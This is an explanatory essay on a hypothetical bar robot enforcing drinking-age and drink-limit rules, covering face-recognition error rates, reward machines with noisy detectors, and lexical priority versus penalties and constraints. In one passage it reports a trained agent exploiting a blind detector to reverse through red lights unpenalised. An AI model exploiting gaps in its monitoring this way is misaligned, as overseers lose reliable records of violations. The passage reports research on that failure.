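### Recognising the same customer

The limit of three drinks and the rule about refused cards require the robot to know whether it has met a customer before. Face recognition does this by comparing two images and calculating how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats them as the same person. It can go wrong in two ways:

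- A *false match* means that the system takes two different people for one.
- A *false non-match* means that it takes two images of one person for two people.

These mistakes produce the merged and split records discussed earlier. A false non-match lets a customer exceed a per-person limit, and a false match wrongs an innocent customer. An occasional false match can also let someone exceed the limit. If the robot takes Ben for Ann when he orders his second beer, it adds the beer to Ann's count, so Ann loses a drink she was entitled to and Ben can later have a fourth.

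The roles of the two errors are reversed when the robot remembers who has shown a valid proof-of-age card. A false non-match only makes it ask an adult for the card again, but a false match lets a minor drink using someone else's proof of age. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, so it makes sense to use a stricter threshold for records that permit something than for records that forbid it.

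The number of people in the room matters as much as the threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the false-match rate is 0.1 per cent per comparison. A new customer walks in, and the robot compares her face with the records of 500 others. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

So a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 has a 39 per cent chance of confusing her with somebody else. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent for this one customer would require a false-match rate of about 1 in 50,000. Across all 500 people there are 124,750 pairs, and at a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent the robot would confuse about 125 of them.

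Comparing each face with fewer records reduces false matches. If the robot has refused ten cards tonight and only needs to know whether a customer is one of those ten people, the chance of mistaking a newcomer for one of them is about 1 per cent, at the same error rate per comparison. The robot can't narrow the records this way for the drinks limit, because it must keep a count for everyone who has had a drink.

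In practice, false matches are not independent. Relatives resemble each other, so a group of cousins at one table is harder to tell apart than 500 strangers. Hanaoka and colleagues also note that many face-recognition programs produce more false matches among people from some regions, including West Africa and China, probably because the training data contained too few people from those regions.

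Even so, identity is easier to recognise than age in one respect. It stays fixed while lighting, expression and the angle of the head vary, and developers have trained face recognition to ignore most of this variation. Age estimation does not yet ignore it as well. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose every day since 2000. The estimates of his age changed by an average of one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the program. Most programs also overestimated his age by several years for years at a time.

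The robot can average out the error from daily fluctuation by taking several pictures, but more pictures won't help with a customer who always looks older than he is. For him, checking his card carefully once and then recognising his face for the rest of the night should be more reliable than estimating his age again with every order.

### Customers who try to deceive the robot

The previous calculations assumed that every card was genuine and belonged to the person who showed it. A minor could instead use a borrowed or forged card, and each calls for a different check. A borrowed card is genuine, so the robot has to compare the photograph with the customer's face. A forged card may carry the customer's own photograph and a false date of birth, in which case the face will match and the robot has to detect the forgery or ask the authority that issues such cards. Persona's check for ChatGPT,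 for example, reads the date of birth on a document and can compare the photograph with a live selfie.

Comparing a face with one card avoids the problem of the crowd, since there is only one comparison. But a false-match rate measured on random pairs of people would understate the risk, because people tend to borrow cards from someone they look like, as when a seventeen-year-old uses her older sister's.

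The same kind of selection affects age estimates. NIST's photographs show people who needed a visa, crossed a border or were arrested, and they had no reason to look older than they were. The minors who try to buy a beer are likely to be those who already pass for adults. In one calculation, Hanaoka and colleagues assume that 60 per cent of 17-year-olds would try to get past a check but only 1.1 per cent of 13-year-olds. They call this model imprecise and suggest that local analysts replace it with their own. The model doesn't account for how old each person looks.

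Minors can also try again. If a 17-year-old has a 2.4 per cent chance of passing and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would raise it to about 22 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because someone who looks sixteen still looks sixteen an hour later, but the estimates fluctuate enough that a second attempt improves the chance of passing. The robot can prevent this by remembering whom it has sent away to fetch a card.

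A man who has reached his limit only needs to look unlike himself to avoid recognition, perhaps with a cap and glasses, whereas a minor has to look convincingly older. Glasses may help a minor too, since the age estimates in a one-minute test video of a researcher tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. NIST's age test did not cover deliberate disguise, make-up or other attempts to fool the camera. Suppliers in the Australian trial were working on defences against fake images, but a defence against held-up photographs does not stop someone from wearing a false moustache.

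### From test photographs to a dim bar

Of NIST's four sets of photographs, the border webcam pictures most closely resemble conditions in a bar. The difference in error rates between these and the office photos varies by program. Yoti's newest program in the 2025 edition estimated that 0.8 per cent of boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over in the office photos, and 7.7 per cent in the border photos. For one of Idemia's programs, the rates were 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. An owner who chose a robot using only the office results could be badly misled about how well it would work in a bar.

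Estimating age from a face is harder in a bar than at a border post. The traveller at the border stands still, faces an officer and is usually alone in the picture. Hanaoka and colleagues also removed photographs in which they detected a second face. Customers in a bar talk, laugh, turn away and crowd together under coloured lights. In the test video, talking, smiling and frowning all made the age estimates fluctuate more. Distance also matters, because a face further from the camera covers fewer pixels. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST has since begun to break down errors by the number of pixels between the eyes. NIST uses mugshots for this, which are well lit.

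The software may not indicate when a picture is too poor to use. Almost every program in NIST's test returned an age for practically every photograph, and Hanaoka and colleagues note that neural networks will process any array of pixels. Unless the designer adds a separate check of image quality, a robot looking at a face in near darkness may still receive an age, such as 26, and serve the beer.

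## Keeping a record with unreliable detectors

A wrong age estimate causes one prohibited serving if the robot judges every order afresh, but it can cause several if the robot keeps a record. Suppose a reward machine tracks whether each customer has proved their age. It starts in "unproven" and moves to "proven" when the card reader reports an adult's card, and the robot serves only customers in "proven". At nine o'clock the reader mistakes a seventeen-year-old's birth year, 2009, for 2000. The machine moves to "proven", and the robot serves that customer at nine, ten and eleven, breaking the rule three times because of one misreading. Rejecting an adult's genuine card does less harm, because the customer can show it again.

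The longer the record, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a detector has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting each event wrong, a record based on fifty events has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, chance of being free of errors.

### Three ways of keeping the record

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents in this position. A reward machine rewards the agent according to what really happens, but the agent cannot see all of it and relies on a detector that works from its history and may be wrong. During training the agent receives the true reward, so something in the training environment must detect the true events correctly. After training, the agent has only its observations and the detector. For the bar, this would mean training the agent in a simulator, or beside staff who know everyone's age, and then having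 it work without them.

They compared three ways of tracking the machine's state:

- *Trusting each report.* The detector says which events happened, and the machine moves accordingly. If the detector thinks that a customer is 60 per cent likely to be an adult, the record says "adult". The paper calls this method "naive".
- *Independent updating.* The detector gives a probability for each event. The agent keeps a belief over the machine's states and updates it at every step as if each report concerned a new, unrelated fact.
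- *Direct prediction.* A neural network predicts the machine's state from the whole history. To train it, the designer needs histories labelled with the correct machine state. The paper's name for this is "temporal dependency modelling".

Li and colleagues then asked which methods would give exactly the right belief if the detector were as good as the agent's history allows. All three do when the agent sees the full state, but only direct prediction is guaranteed to give the right belief under partial observability. The correct belief depends only on the history, so an ideal predictor could output it.

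Their counterexamples for the other two methods also apply to the bar. Here the machine records whether the robot has served a minor tonight. The robot has served one customer, who was equally likely to be seventeen or twenty-five, so the correct belief in a violation is 50 per cent. A robot that trusts each report can record only "yes" or "no". Independent updating can represent the 50 per cent, but it fails if the customer then shows a genuine card proving an age of twenty-five. The correct belief falls to zero, while independent updating stays at 50 per cent, because the machine cannot leave the "violation" state and a new report affects only the next transition. Direct prediction can use the card to reinterpret the earlier serving.

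The paper also proves that the choice of detector does not change the agent's best possible policy, since a detector only processes a history that the agent already has. A good detector makes that policy easier to learn, but it cannot distinguish between two customers whose histories are identical.

### Five looks at one face

Li and colleagues illustrate the flaw in independent updating with a robot that mines for gold and cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. It gives one spot a 30 per cent chance of containing gold. After one dig there, it correctly believes there is a 30 per cent chance that it has gold. After a second dig there, independent updating raises the belief to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The correct figure remains 30 per cent, because either every dig there yields gold or none does, and the robot has learned nothing about which is true.

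Suppose the bar replaces the card reader with a camera, and the machine moves to "proven" on the event "this customer is an adult". The camera software gives a certain face a 30 per cent chance of being an adult's. If the robot treats each look at that face as independent, its belief that the machine is in "proven" reaches 83 per cent after five looks. With the usual rewards of +1 for serving an adult and −10 for serving a minor, serving is worthwhile when the chance that the customer is an adult is above 91 per cent. A robot that relied on its belief would therefore serve after the seventh look, when the belief reaches 92 per cent. The true chance is still 30 per cent, so serving loses 6.7 on average.

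The same formula is correct when each look is at a different person. In the earlier example, a customer whom the visual check did not flag had a 1-in-73 chance of being a minor. After the robot has served fifty such customers, independent updating correctly gives a chance of about 50 per cent that at least one was a minor. After it has served three drinks to one of them, independent updating gives about 1 in 25, but the chance that this customer is a minor is still 1 in 73.

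One remedy is to count each customer only once, as the miner could count each spot once. The robot then has to recognise when it is seeing the same person again. Li and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't scale to settings where situations never repeat exactly but still share a hidden fact, as when the same face appears under changing light.

Repeated looks can lead to violations or refusals, depending on which sign the robot waits for. If it waits for a sign of adulthood, it will eventually clear everyone, including minors. If it waits for a sign that the customer is a minor, a 10 per cent chance of mistaking an adult for a minor on one look grows to 52 per cent over seven looks, and the robot turns away adults who stay at the counter too long.

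### The reversing car and the unvisited kitchen

Li and colleagues tested the methods on the gold mine and three larger simulations. In the first, a car had to fetch a package and bring it home past a traffic light. In the second, a cleaning robot had to make sure three chores were done before it left the house. In the third, a robot car had to find a pillar of a named colour. For each larger task, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, which came to 103,000 steps for the traffic light and 3.7 million for the pillars. They averaged the results over eight runs.

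In all four tasks, direct prediction performed about as well as an agent that was told the true events. A recurrent network, which has a memory but no reward machine, made little progress on any of them. The other two methods worked in some tasks and failed in others.

| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting each report | Digs up pyrite and delivers it | Reverses through red lights | Goes in and does the chores |
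| Independent updating | Digs repeatedly in the same spots | Waits for green | Stays outside |
| Direct prediction | Digs in several spots | Waits for green | Goes in and does the chores |

The car had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the light when it reversed into the junction. Because the light was red less than half the time, a detector limited to yes or no will always report that the reversing car has not run a red light. The agent that relied on this detector learned to reverse through the junction because this was faster. In training, the agent received the true penalty, but only when it returned home. By then its record showed no violation, so the penalty probably seemed random.

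This failure matters most for prohibitions, because missing information counts as compliance whenever violations are less likely than not. Nine in ten of the bar's customers are adults, so a robot that relied on such a detector could serve all 1,000 customers with its camera off and record no violations, even though it had served 100 minors.

The cleaning robot made the opposite kind of mistake. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot could find out only by entering the kitchen. With independent updating, every step it spent outside counted as a new one-in-three chance that the chore was done. After ten steps its belief that each chore was done would be 98 per cent, so it had no reason to go in. The agent that trusted each report did go in, but for a poor reason. Its detector reported every chore as not done because a one-in-three chance is less than half.

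In the pillar task, all three methods learned to act well, even though only direct prediction was accurate on a test set of random journeys. The detectors were least certain when the car was on the borderline of being close enough to a pillar to count as touching it, and the trained cars avoided this uncertainty by driving closer. A drinks robot could likewise reduce its uncertainty by leaning in or turning on a light, if its reward function made that worthwhile.

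### Vision-language models as detectors

Training a detector for every fact in a rule takes a lot of labelled data. A general vision-language model might detect these facts without any. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on recorded journeys from the traffic task, asking it for the colour of the square the car was in. Beliefs based on its answers were nearly as accurate as those based on the purpose-built detector. Naming the colour of a square is easy, though, and no model can identify the colour of a light that is out of view.

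Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, trained agents on the reports of a newer model, Gemma-4-31B. They also improved on independent updating by adding knowledge of how often the model misses or falsely reports each event, and of which events can occur together and in what order. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it opens, a report of an open drawer is probably false while the drawer is locked. In the bar, a report of a valid card is probably false if nobody has handed one over.

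The table gives the share of episodes in which agents succeeded, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the results for agents that received the true facts.

| Task | Trusting each report | Independent updating | Parac, Ardon and colleagues' method | True facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and a window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
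| Collect three balls, never pick up a box | 55% | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| Visit three objects, always avoid triangles | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The extra knowledge makes a large difference with the drawer and window, but it only partly makes up for the model's frequent errors in telling when they are closed. In the last two tasks, which contain prohibitions, the tracking method hardly matters because the model recognises shapes and colours almost perfectly. The failures in the ball task must have another cause, since they are nearly as common with the true facts. The success rates also don't distinguish between an agent that picked up a box and one that just failed to collect the balls.

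When Parac, Ardon and colleagues deliberately flipped 2 per cent of the reports, success in the triangle task fell from 95 to 85 per cent with their method and to 70 per cent for agents that trusted each report. In good photographs, the best age-estimation software mistakes about 2 per cent of 17-year-olds for people of 25 or over. The researchers' method also needs some labelled examples to measure the model's error rates. They say it works best for visually unambiguous facts, and a person's age is much harder to judge by sight than a triangle.

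### Learning the machine from noisy events

The agents so far trained with a machine that somebody had written for them. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, present a method called Prob-IRM that learns the machine too. It works in four steps:

1. Bayes' rule turns each sensor report into a probability. In a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines, a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time gives only a 65 per cent chance of coffee when it fires, because so many cells have none.
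2. From each episode, the program draws ten possible sequences of events according to these probabilities.
3. A program called ILASP, which infers logical rules from examples, searches for a simple machine that explains which episodes ended in success or failure and which were unfinished. Each example has a weight. ILASP leaves an example unexplained if covering it would complicate the machine by more than that weight.
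4. The agent trains with this machine, using independent updating to track its state. If the machine predicts the outcomes of episodes too poorly, ILASP looks for a better one, and the agent starts training again.

The tests took place in a simulated office, where the agent had to fetch coffee or visit places in a set order, and in a tank of moving balls that it had to touch in order of colour. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first events each task required could be noisy, and they were correct 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time.

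Prob-IRM solved nearly all the tasks and usually performed almost as well as agents given a correct, hand-written machine. On the longest office task it reached only 80 per cent, because one difficult set of maps lowered the average. Recurrent networks failed all three office tasks, even with perfect sensors, and solved only the two easier ball tasks. An older method that learns machines but assumes error-free sensor reports did well in the office without noise but poorly with it.

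The method has trouble with long sequences. When each report was right 80 per cent of the time, agents learned to visit three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. At that rate, five reports in a row are all right only about a third of the time, so the program gets few clean examples. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, puts the practical limit at about 75 per cent when all the relevant sensors are noisy.

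Prob-IRM also has the flaw in independent updating. In the paper's example, an agent that stays next to a possible coffee machine raises its belief from 65 to 88 to 96 per cent in three steps without learning anything. Parac and colleagues report that this had little effect in their experiments. But when all three sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small chances of a false report added up at every step until the agent wrongly concluded that it had finished. A correct rule can therefore perform worse than an incorrect one if the agent tracks it poorly.

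### When violations are rare

Prob-IRM's weak point for learning a prohibition is that, as Parac and colleagues warn, a rare but valid sequence of events can look like noise, receive a low weight and be left out of the machine. As a precaution, they weight examples so that failures count as much in total as successes, however few failures there are. They also generate examples from the previous machine, so that the new one can keep a rule after the agent has learned to obey it and no longer produces violations.

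Violations can be common at the start of training. The coffee task bans bumping into decorations, and an agent that moves at random bumps into them more often than it delivers coffee. Without the weighting, the first machine contained only the ban.

Both precautions depend on somebody noticing the violations. Prob-IRM assumes the agent knows for certain how each episode ended, which Parac and colleagues consider reasonable when a human or other supervisor can judge the result. A supervisor can see whether the coffee arrived, but not whether a customer was seventeen. If nobody notices an illegal sale, that night goes into the data as a success and counts as evidence against the rule.

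The bar doesn't have to learn the rule about minors, because the law states it. Direct prediction is therefore a better fit, but it also needs examples of violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of a machine's transitions may occur too rarely for a predictor to learn them. Suppose the door staff stop most minors, so that only one serving in 1,000 goes to a minor. A data set of 2,000 servings would contain about two violations. A predictor that always predicted "no violation" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so its average accuracy would not show that it missed every violation. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes a way to learn a substitute for the machine's state without access to the machine, but the method's guarantee also requires sufficiently accurate predictions.

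A designer with a simulator can make half the customers minors. This produces plenty of violations to learn from, but minors are then more common in the simulation than in the bar. When the visual check flags a simulated customer, there is an 82 per cent chance that the person is under age, compared with 33 per cent in the bar. To correct for this, the designer must know roughly what proportion of the real customers are minors.

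Most tasks in these experiments also allow a second attempt. For example, a miner that doubts it has gold can dig somewhere else. But a robot cannot undo serving a minor. As with face recognition, a record that permits something should meet the stricter standard, so any serious doubt about a card should return the record to "unproven".

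## What "never" means when a violation is always possible

The amount of risk the rule allows determines how much doubt about a card should make the robot refuse a drink. Taken literally, "never serve alcohol to minors" allows no risk, but a robot that cannot see ages takes some whenever it serves, even after checking a card. The designer therefore has to choose among three plausible readings of "never" to decide what the robot should do with a customer who is a minor with probability p.

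### Three readings

The mildest reading is that serving a minor is very bad but still comparable with other things. If serving an adult earns b, serving a minor costs L and refusing earns nothing, serving is better on average than refusing whenever

p < b / (b + L).

With a sale worth 1, the usual penalty of 10 puts this threshold at 1 in 11, and a penalty of 1,000 puts it at 1 in 1,001. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, so the robot will always accept some risk of breaking the rule to make a sale. It will accept more risk for a more valuable sale. With a penalty of 1,000, an order of champagne worth a hundred beers raises the threshold from 0.1 to 9 per cent, so the robot will sell champagne to some people it would refuse a beer.

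A stricter reading is that no benefit makes up for a violation. An infinite penalty can express this, but it cannot distinguish large risks from small ones. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 1 in 100 million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor may pick any of them.

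*Strict priority*, which philosophers call lexical priority, avoids this by comparing options by their risk of a violation, and by their benefits only if the risks are equal. It picks the third medicine. In the bar, however, it gives the same result as the infinite penalty. The robot can always refuse, which carries no risk, so it must refuse everyone whose p is above zero and can serve no one.

The third reading caps the risk. The robot may serve if p is at most, say, 1 per cent, and must refuse above that, whatever the sale is worth. The table applies the readings to three customers. The first two probabilities come from the earlier visual check, and the third is an invented figure for people who show a card that looks valid.

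| Customer | p | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 1,000 | Strict priority | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the camera | 1 in 3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Not flagged | 1 in 73 | Serve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Showed a card | 1 in 10,000 | Serve | Serve | Refuse | Serve |

The cap looks like a sensible compromise until the risks add up. If the robot serves 100 customers who each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being a minor, the chance of at least one violation is

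1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

In a bar with 100 customers a night, keeping the chance of a violation at 1 per cent for the whole night would require a cap of about 0.01 per cent for each customer. Even then, the chance of at least one violation over 300 nights would be 95 per cent. The designer therefore has to specify whether a cap covers a customer, a night or the robot's working life. If it covers a night, the robot may have to refuse a woman at eleven because of the risks it took with other people at nine.

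A cap for each customer also gives no weight to risks below it. If p is 0.9 per cent, the robot has no reason to ask for a card, even if asking would barely reduce its reward. A finite penalty avoids both problems. It gives every risk some weight, and a hundred customers at 1 per cent each carry the same total expected penalty as one certain violation.

### The continuity axiom

The second reading is the one that a reward function has trouble expressing, and decision theory can say exactly why. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a ranking of risky options amounts to maximising the expected value of a single number if, and only if, it satisfies four axioms. Bowling and colleagues build on this result. In plain words, the axioms are:

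- *Completeness.* For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

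Let A be a sale to an adult, B a refusal and C a sale to a minor. With a penalty of 10, the mixture that continuity requires is ten chances in eleven of A and one in eleven of C, which is exactly as good as B. Under strict priority no such mixture exists, because any chance of C, however small, makes the mixture worse than B, and with no chance of C the mixture is just A, which is better than B. No single number can therefore represent this ranking.

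Four axioms are enough to assign a number to a whole evening. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, to split that number into a reward for each step. Roughly, it says that putting the same event before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. This factor becomes the discount factor, which may differ between events. They prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal, in this sense, exactly when the goal satisfies all five axioms. The earlier task of serving exactly one of Ann and Ben fails the fifth axiom, and strict priority fails the fourth.

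Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy continuity. Martin Smith doubts that it does, since many people would say that a minor benefit never justifies a risk of severe harm, however small the risk. But the same people will drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend something for a headache, though the drive could kill somebody, which suggests that they accept continuity more than they say.

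In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without the axiom, if a ranking satisfies the other three, one can still maximise expected value, but the value is a list of numbers instead of one. To compare two lists, one looks at the first number in each, moves on to the second only if the first numbers are equal, and so on. A dictionary orders words by their letters in the same way, which is why the technical name for strict priority is *lexicographic ordering*.

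Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open, but Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that two numbers are enough for a single kind of disaster. Under their axiom, *Safety First*, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. Given this axiom and continuity among the safe options, the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome and the second measures ordinary reward. They extend the result to sequential decisions. In one example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side of a map because the other side is safer, but it goes for the reward when it starts from a place where both sides are equally risky.

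In the sequential version, nothing after the first unsafe event counts, so it makes no difference how many more violations follow. Suppose one policy for the bar robot has a 2 per cent chance of a camera failure that leads it to serve fifty minors, and another has a 3 per cent chance of serving one. The safety-first ranking places the first policy higher, even though it averages one violation a night and the second averages 0.03. A designer who cares how many minors get a drink should put the expected number of violations first on the list, which Hausner's framework also allows.

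### Ranking policies and finding the best one

Continuity concerns preferences between lotteries, but a designer usually wants to know about policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a single Markov reward could order all policies the same way as a given rule for combining several rewards. They prove that if any single Markov reward can, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can. Strict priority is not a weighted sum, and neither is a constraint, which maximises one reward while requiring another to reach a set level. So no single Markov reward orders policies as either rule does, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy meets.

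The bar shows why, even when the robot can see ages. Take 900 adults and 100 minors, count 1 for each sale to an adult and subtract 1,000 for each sale to a minor. Compare two policies:

- The robot refuses everyone. The total is 0.
- The robot serves all the adults and also serves each minor with a probability of 0.1 per cent. It makes 900 sales and 0.1 violations on average, for a total of 800.

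The weighted sum ranks the second policy above the first, and strict priority reverses that order. Raising the penalty doesn't remove this disagreement, because one can always pick a policy that serves minors even more rarely.

The usual reply is that neither of these policies is the best one. The best is to serve every adult and no minor, and the weighted sum and strict priority agree on that. This agreement is no accident. In any known environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty selects the same policy as strict priority:

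1. There are finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and whatever the reward function, at least one of them is optimal.
2. Among these policies, find the lowest expected number of violations. Let Δ be the gap between it and the next lowest.
3. Let G be the largest difference in other rewards between any two of these policies.
4. Set the penalty above G/Δ. A policy with more violations than necessary then loses more than G in penalties and cannot gain more than G elsewhere.

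The optimal policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those with the fewest possible violations. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Skalse and Abate also accept that the problem is rather trivial if only the optimal policy matters.

They insist on the full ordering because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. The Pac-Man results support this worry, since the agents still ate the occasional ghost despite a large penalty. But it doesn't follow that strict priority ranks imperfect policies better. In the example, it ranks a closed bar above one that serves 900 adults and has about a one-in-ten chance of serving a single minor. Many owners, and perhaps some legislators, would disagree with that ranking.

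The more practical objection is that G/Δ depends on the environment. If the robot can see ages, one bound on the penalty works in every bar, but when ages are hidden, Δ can be tiny. To make the robot refuse unflagged customers, who have a 1-in-73 chance of being minors, the penalty has to exceed 72 sales. If better door staff reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000, the penalty has to exceed 9,999 sales. Whatever penalty the designer chooses, there is some bar where p is small enough that the robot will serve them.

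Even one bar can cause this problem. If the camera software produces a continuous score, p may come arbitrarily close to zero, so the designer has no smallest risk to calculate with. Skalse and Abate object more generally that needing such detailed knowledge defeats the point of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments nobody has mapped.

For the robot that cannot see ages, though, these huge penalties reproduce the policy of refusing everyone. A designer who wants the bar to stay open does not want avoiding every possible violation to take strict priority, so it matters less than it seems that no reward expresses that priority everywhere.

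### Limiting the expected number of violations

Engineers who want to limit violations rather than penalise them often use a *constrained Markov decision process*, which is an MDP with several reward functions. The agent maximises the expected total of one while keeping the expected totals of the others within set limits. The grid experiment with the hidden position used this kind of limit. In the bar, the robot could maximise sales while keeping the expected number of violations below a set number.

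Such a limit handles accumulating risk better than a cap for each customer, because expected numbers of violations can be added across customers. It also limits the chance of at least one violation, which can't exceed the expected number. With a limit of 0.01 expected violations a night, the probability of a night without violations is at least 99 per cent, however many customers come.

However, the optimal policies can be odd. Take the thousand customers from before, with no cards, and allow 5 expected violations a night. The visual check leaves 720 adults and 10 minors unflagged, so serving all of them would exceed the limit. Using only the camera image, the robot does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to serve each unflagged customer, which means serving 360 adults and 5 minors on average. Two customers who look the same to the robot can then be treated differently only because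 of the coin. If the robot also counts customers, it can do equally well without a coin by serving unflagged customers until half the expected crowd has ordered and then refusing everyone, but that would be no easier to explain to a customer.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, points out that random treatment is hard to justify where people expect accountability and explanations. But the best deterministic policy may be much worse than the best randomized one. Even determining whether a memoryless deterministic policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for doing it.

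The best policy can also depend on where the agent might have started, even when the agent knows where it is. In Szepesvári's smallest example, the agent starts on the left or the right, and only the first step counts. On the right, it earns 1 point of reward and 1 on a second score. On the left, it can stay and get nothing, or move, which earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 on the second score. The second score must not be negative on average. If the agent has a 60 per cent chance of starting on the left, it should move from there two times in three. If the chance is 80 per cent, it should move one time in four, and if it always starts on the left, it should never move.

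The same happens in the bar if the limit stays at 5 minors served a night. With 1,000 customers, the robot serves half of those who pass the visual check. With 500 customers and the same share of minors, only 5 minors pass, so the robot can serve everyone who passes. A customer's chance of getting a beer therefore depends on how many customers the robot expects that night.

In the coin-toss example, no penalty is sure to produce the same policy as the limit. The robot serves the whole unflagged group if the penalty is below 72 and refuses them all if it is above 72. At exactly 72, serving the group earns 720 − 10 × 72 = 0, the same as refusing it. Every way of treating the group then earns the same, so training could just as well produce a robot that serves all of them or none. Szepesvári shows that whenever the best policy under a limit has to be random, the matching penalty makes it only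 one of many optimal policies, including some that break the limit.

Bowling and colleagues trace the odd behaviour to the axioms. Constraints can violate both continuity and independence. To see how they can violate independence, suppose the limit is one expected violation a night, policy A makes 60 sales with 1 violation, and policy B makes 100 sales with 2. A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the bar opens each evening. A then averages 30 sales and half a violation, while B averages 50 sales and 1 violation. Both are within the limit, so B is now better, even though the same coin flip was added to both policies.

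Strict priority satisfies independence. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that under strict priority, every finite environment has a policy without randomness or memory that is optimal from every starting point, as in an ordinary MDP. The proof assumes that later violations count for less than earlier ones, but their safety-first model doesn't discount the chance of a violation, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that model.

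A limit of zero and strict priority lead to the same policy whenever zero risk is possible. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe region. Both methods make the agent go around the region, while a penalty or a limit above zero can let it cut through a corner of it. If every route carries some risk, a limit of zero has no solution, but strict priority still picks the safest route.

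### Absolute rules and risk in ethics

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions, which forbid an act whatever good it might do. One example is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how sure a court would then have to be that a defendant is guilty. If it has to be certain, it can never punish anyone. If the prohibition applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will hardly ever apply. In the bar, that version would let the robot serve a customer who is 99 per cent likely to be a minor. The remaining option is to set a threshold for the probability of innocence, which is again a cap on risk.

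Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had already argued against probability thresholds with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting the skier can prevent it. Suppose morality permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing an innocent one, meaning someone who doesn't know what they are doing. If one may shoot when the chance of innocence is below 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 9 per cent chance of being innocent, then one may shoot each skier considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 17 per cent, so one may not shoot both. If a single bullet could hit both skiers, whether one may kill them would seem to depend on whether one used one bullet or two.

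Suppose a robot may not take any action that has more than a 1 per cent chance of serving beer to a minor. If two customers each have a 0.9 per cent chance of being a minor, the robot may serve them one after the other. It may not bring both beers on one tray, because that single action has a 1.8 per cent chance of serving a minor.

Thresholds violate a principle that Huemer states: if it is all right to do A whether or not one does B, and all right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is all right to do both. A defender could apply the threshold to the total risk of a series of acts instead, but Huemer replies that this would shut down the courts. Even if judges convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials would push the total risk far above it. It is also unclear whose risks should be added together. If each juror has a separate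 risk allowance, people who have served before need stronger evidence to convict than newcomers do. Likewise, a robot that has worked since opening time might have to refuse a customer whom its replacement could serve.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by considering what each person can object to. If the prohibition protects individuals, the risk to one skier does not add to the risk to the other, because neither can complain about the other's risk. The 63 per cent chance of a violation among 100 customers would then wrong nobody, so long as the risk to each was acceptable.

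This reply depends on which risk counts. The robot faces a 1-in-73 chance that an unflagged customer is a minor. But a seventeen-year-old who goes to the bar has a 1-in-10 chance of getting past the camera, and they or their parents might object to that risk.

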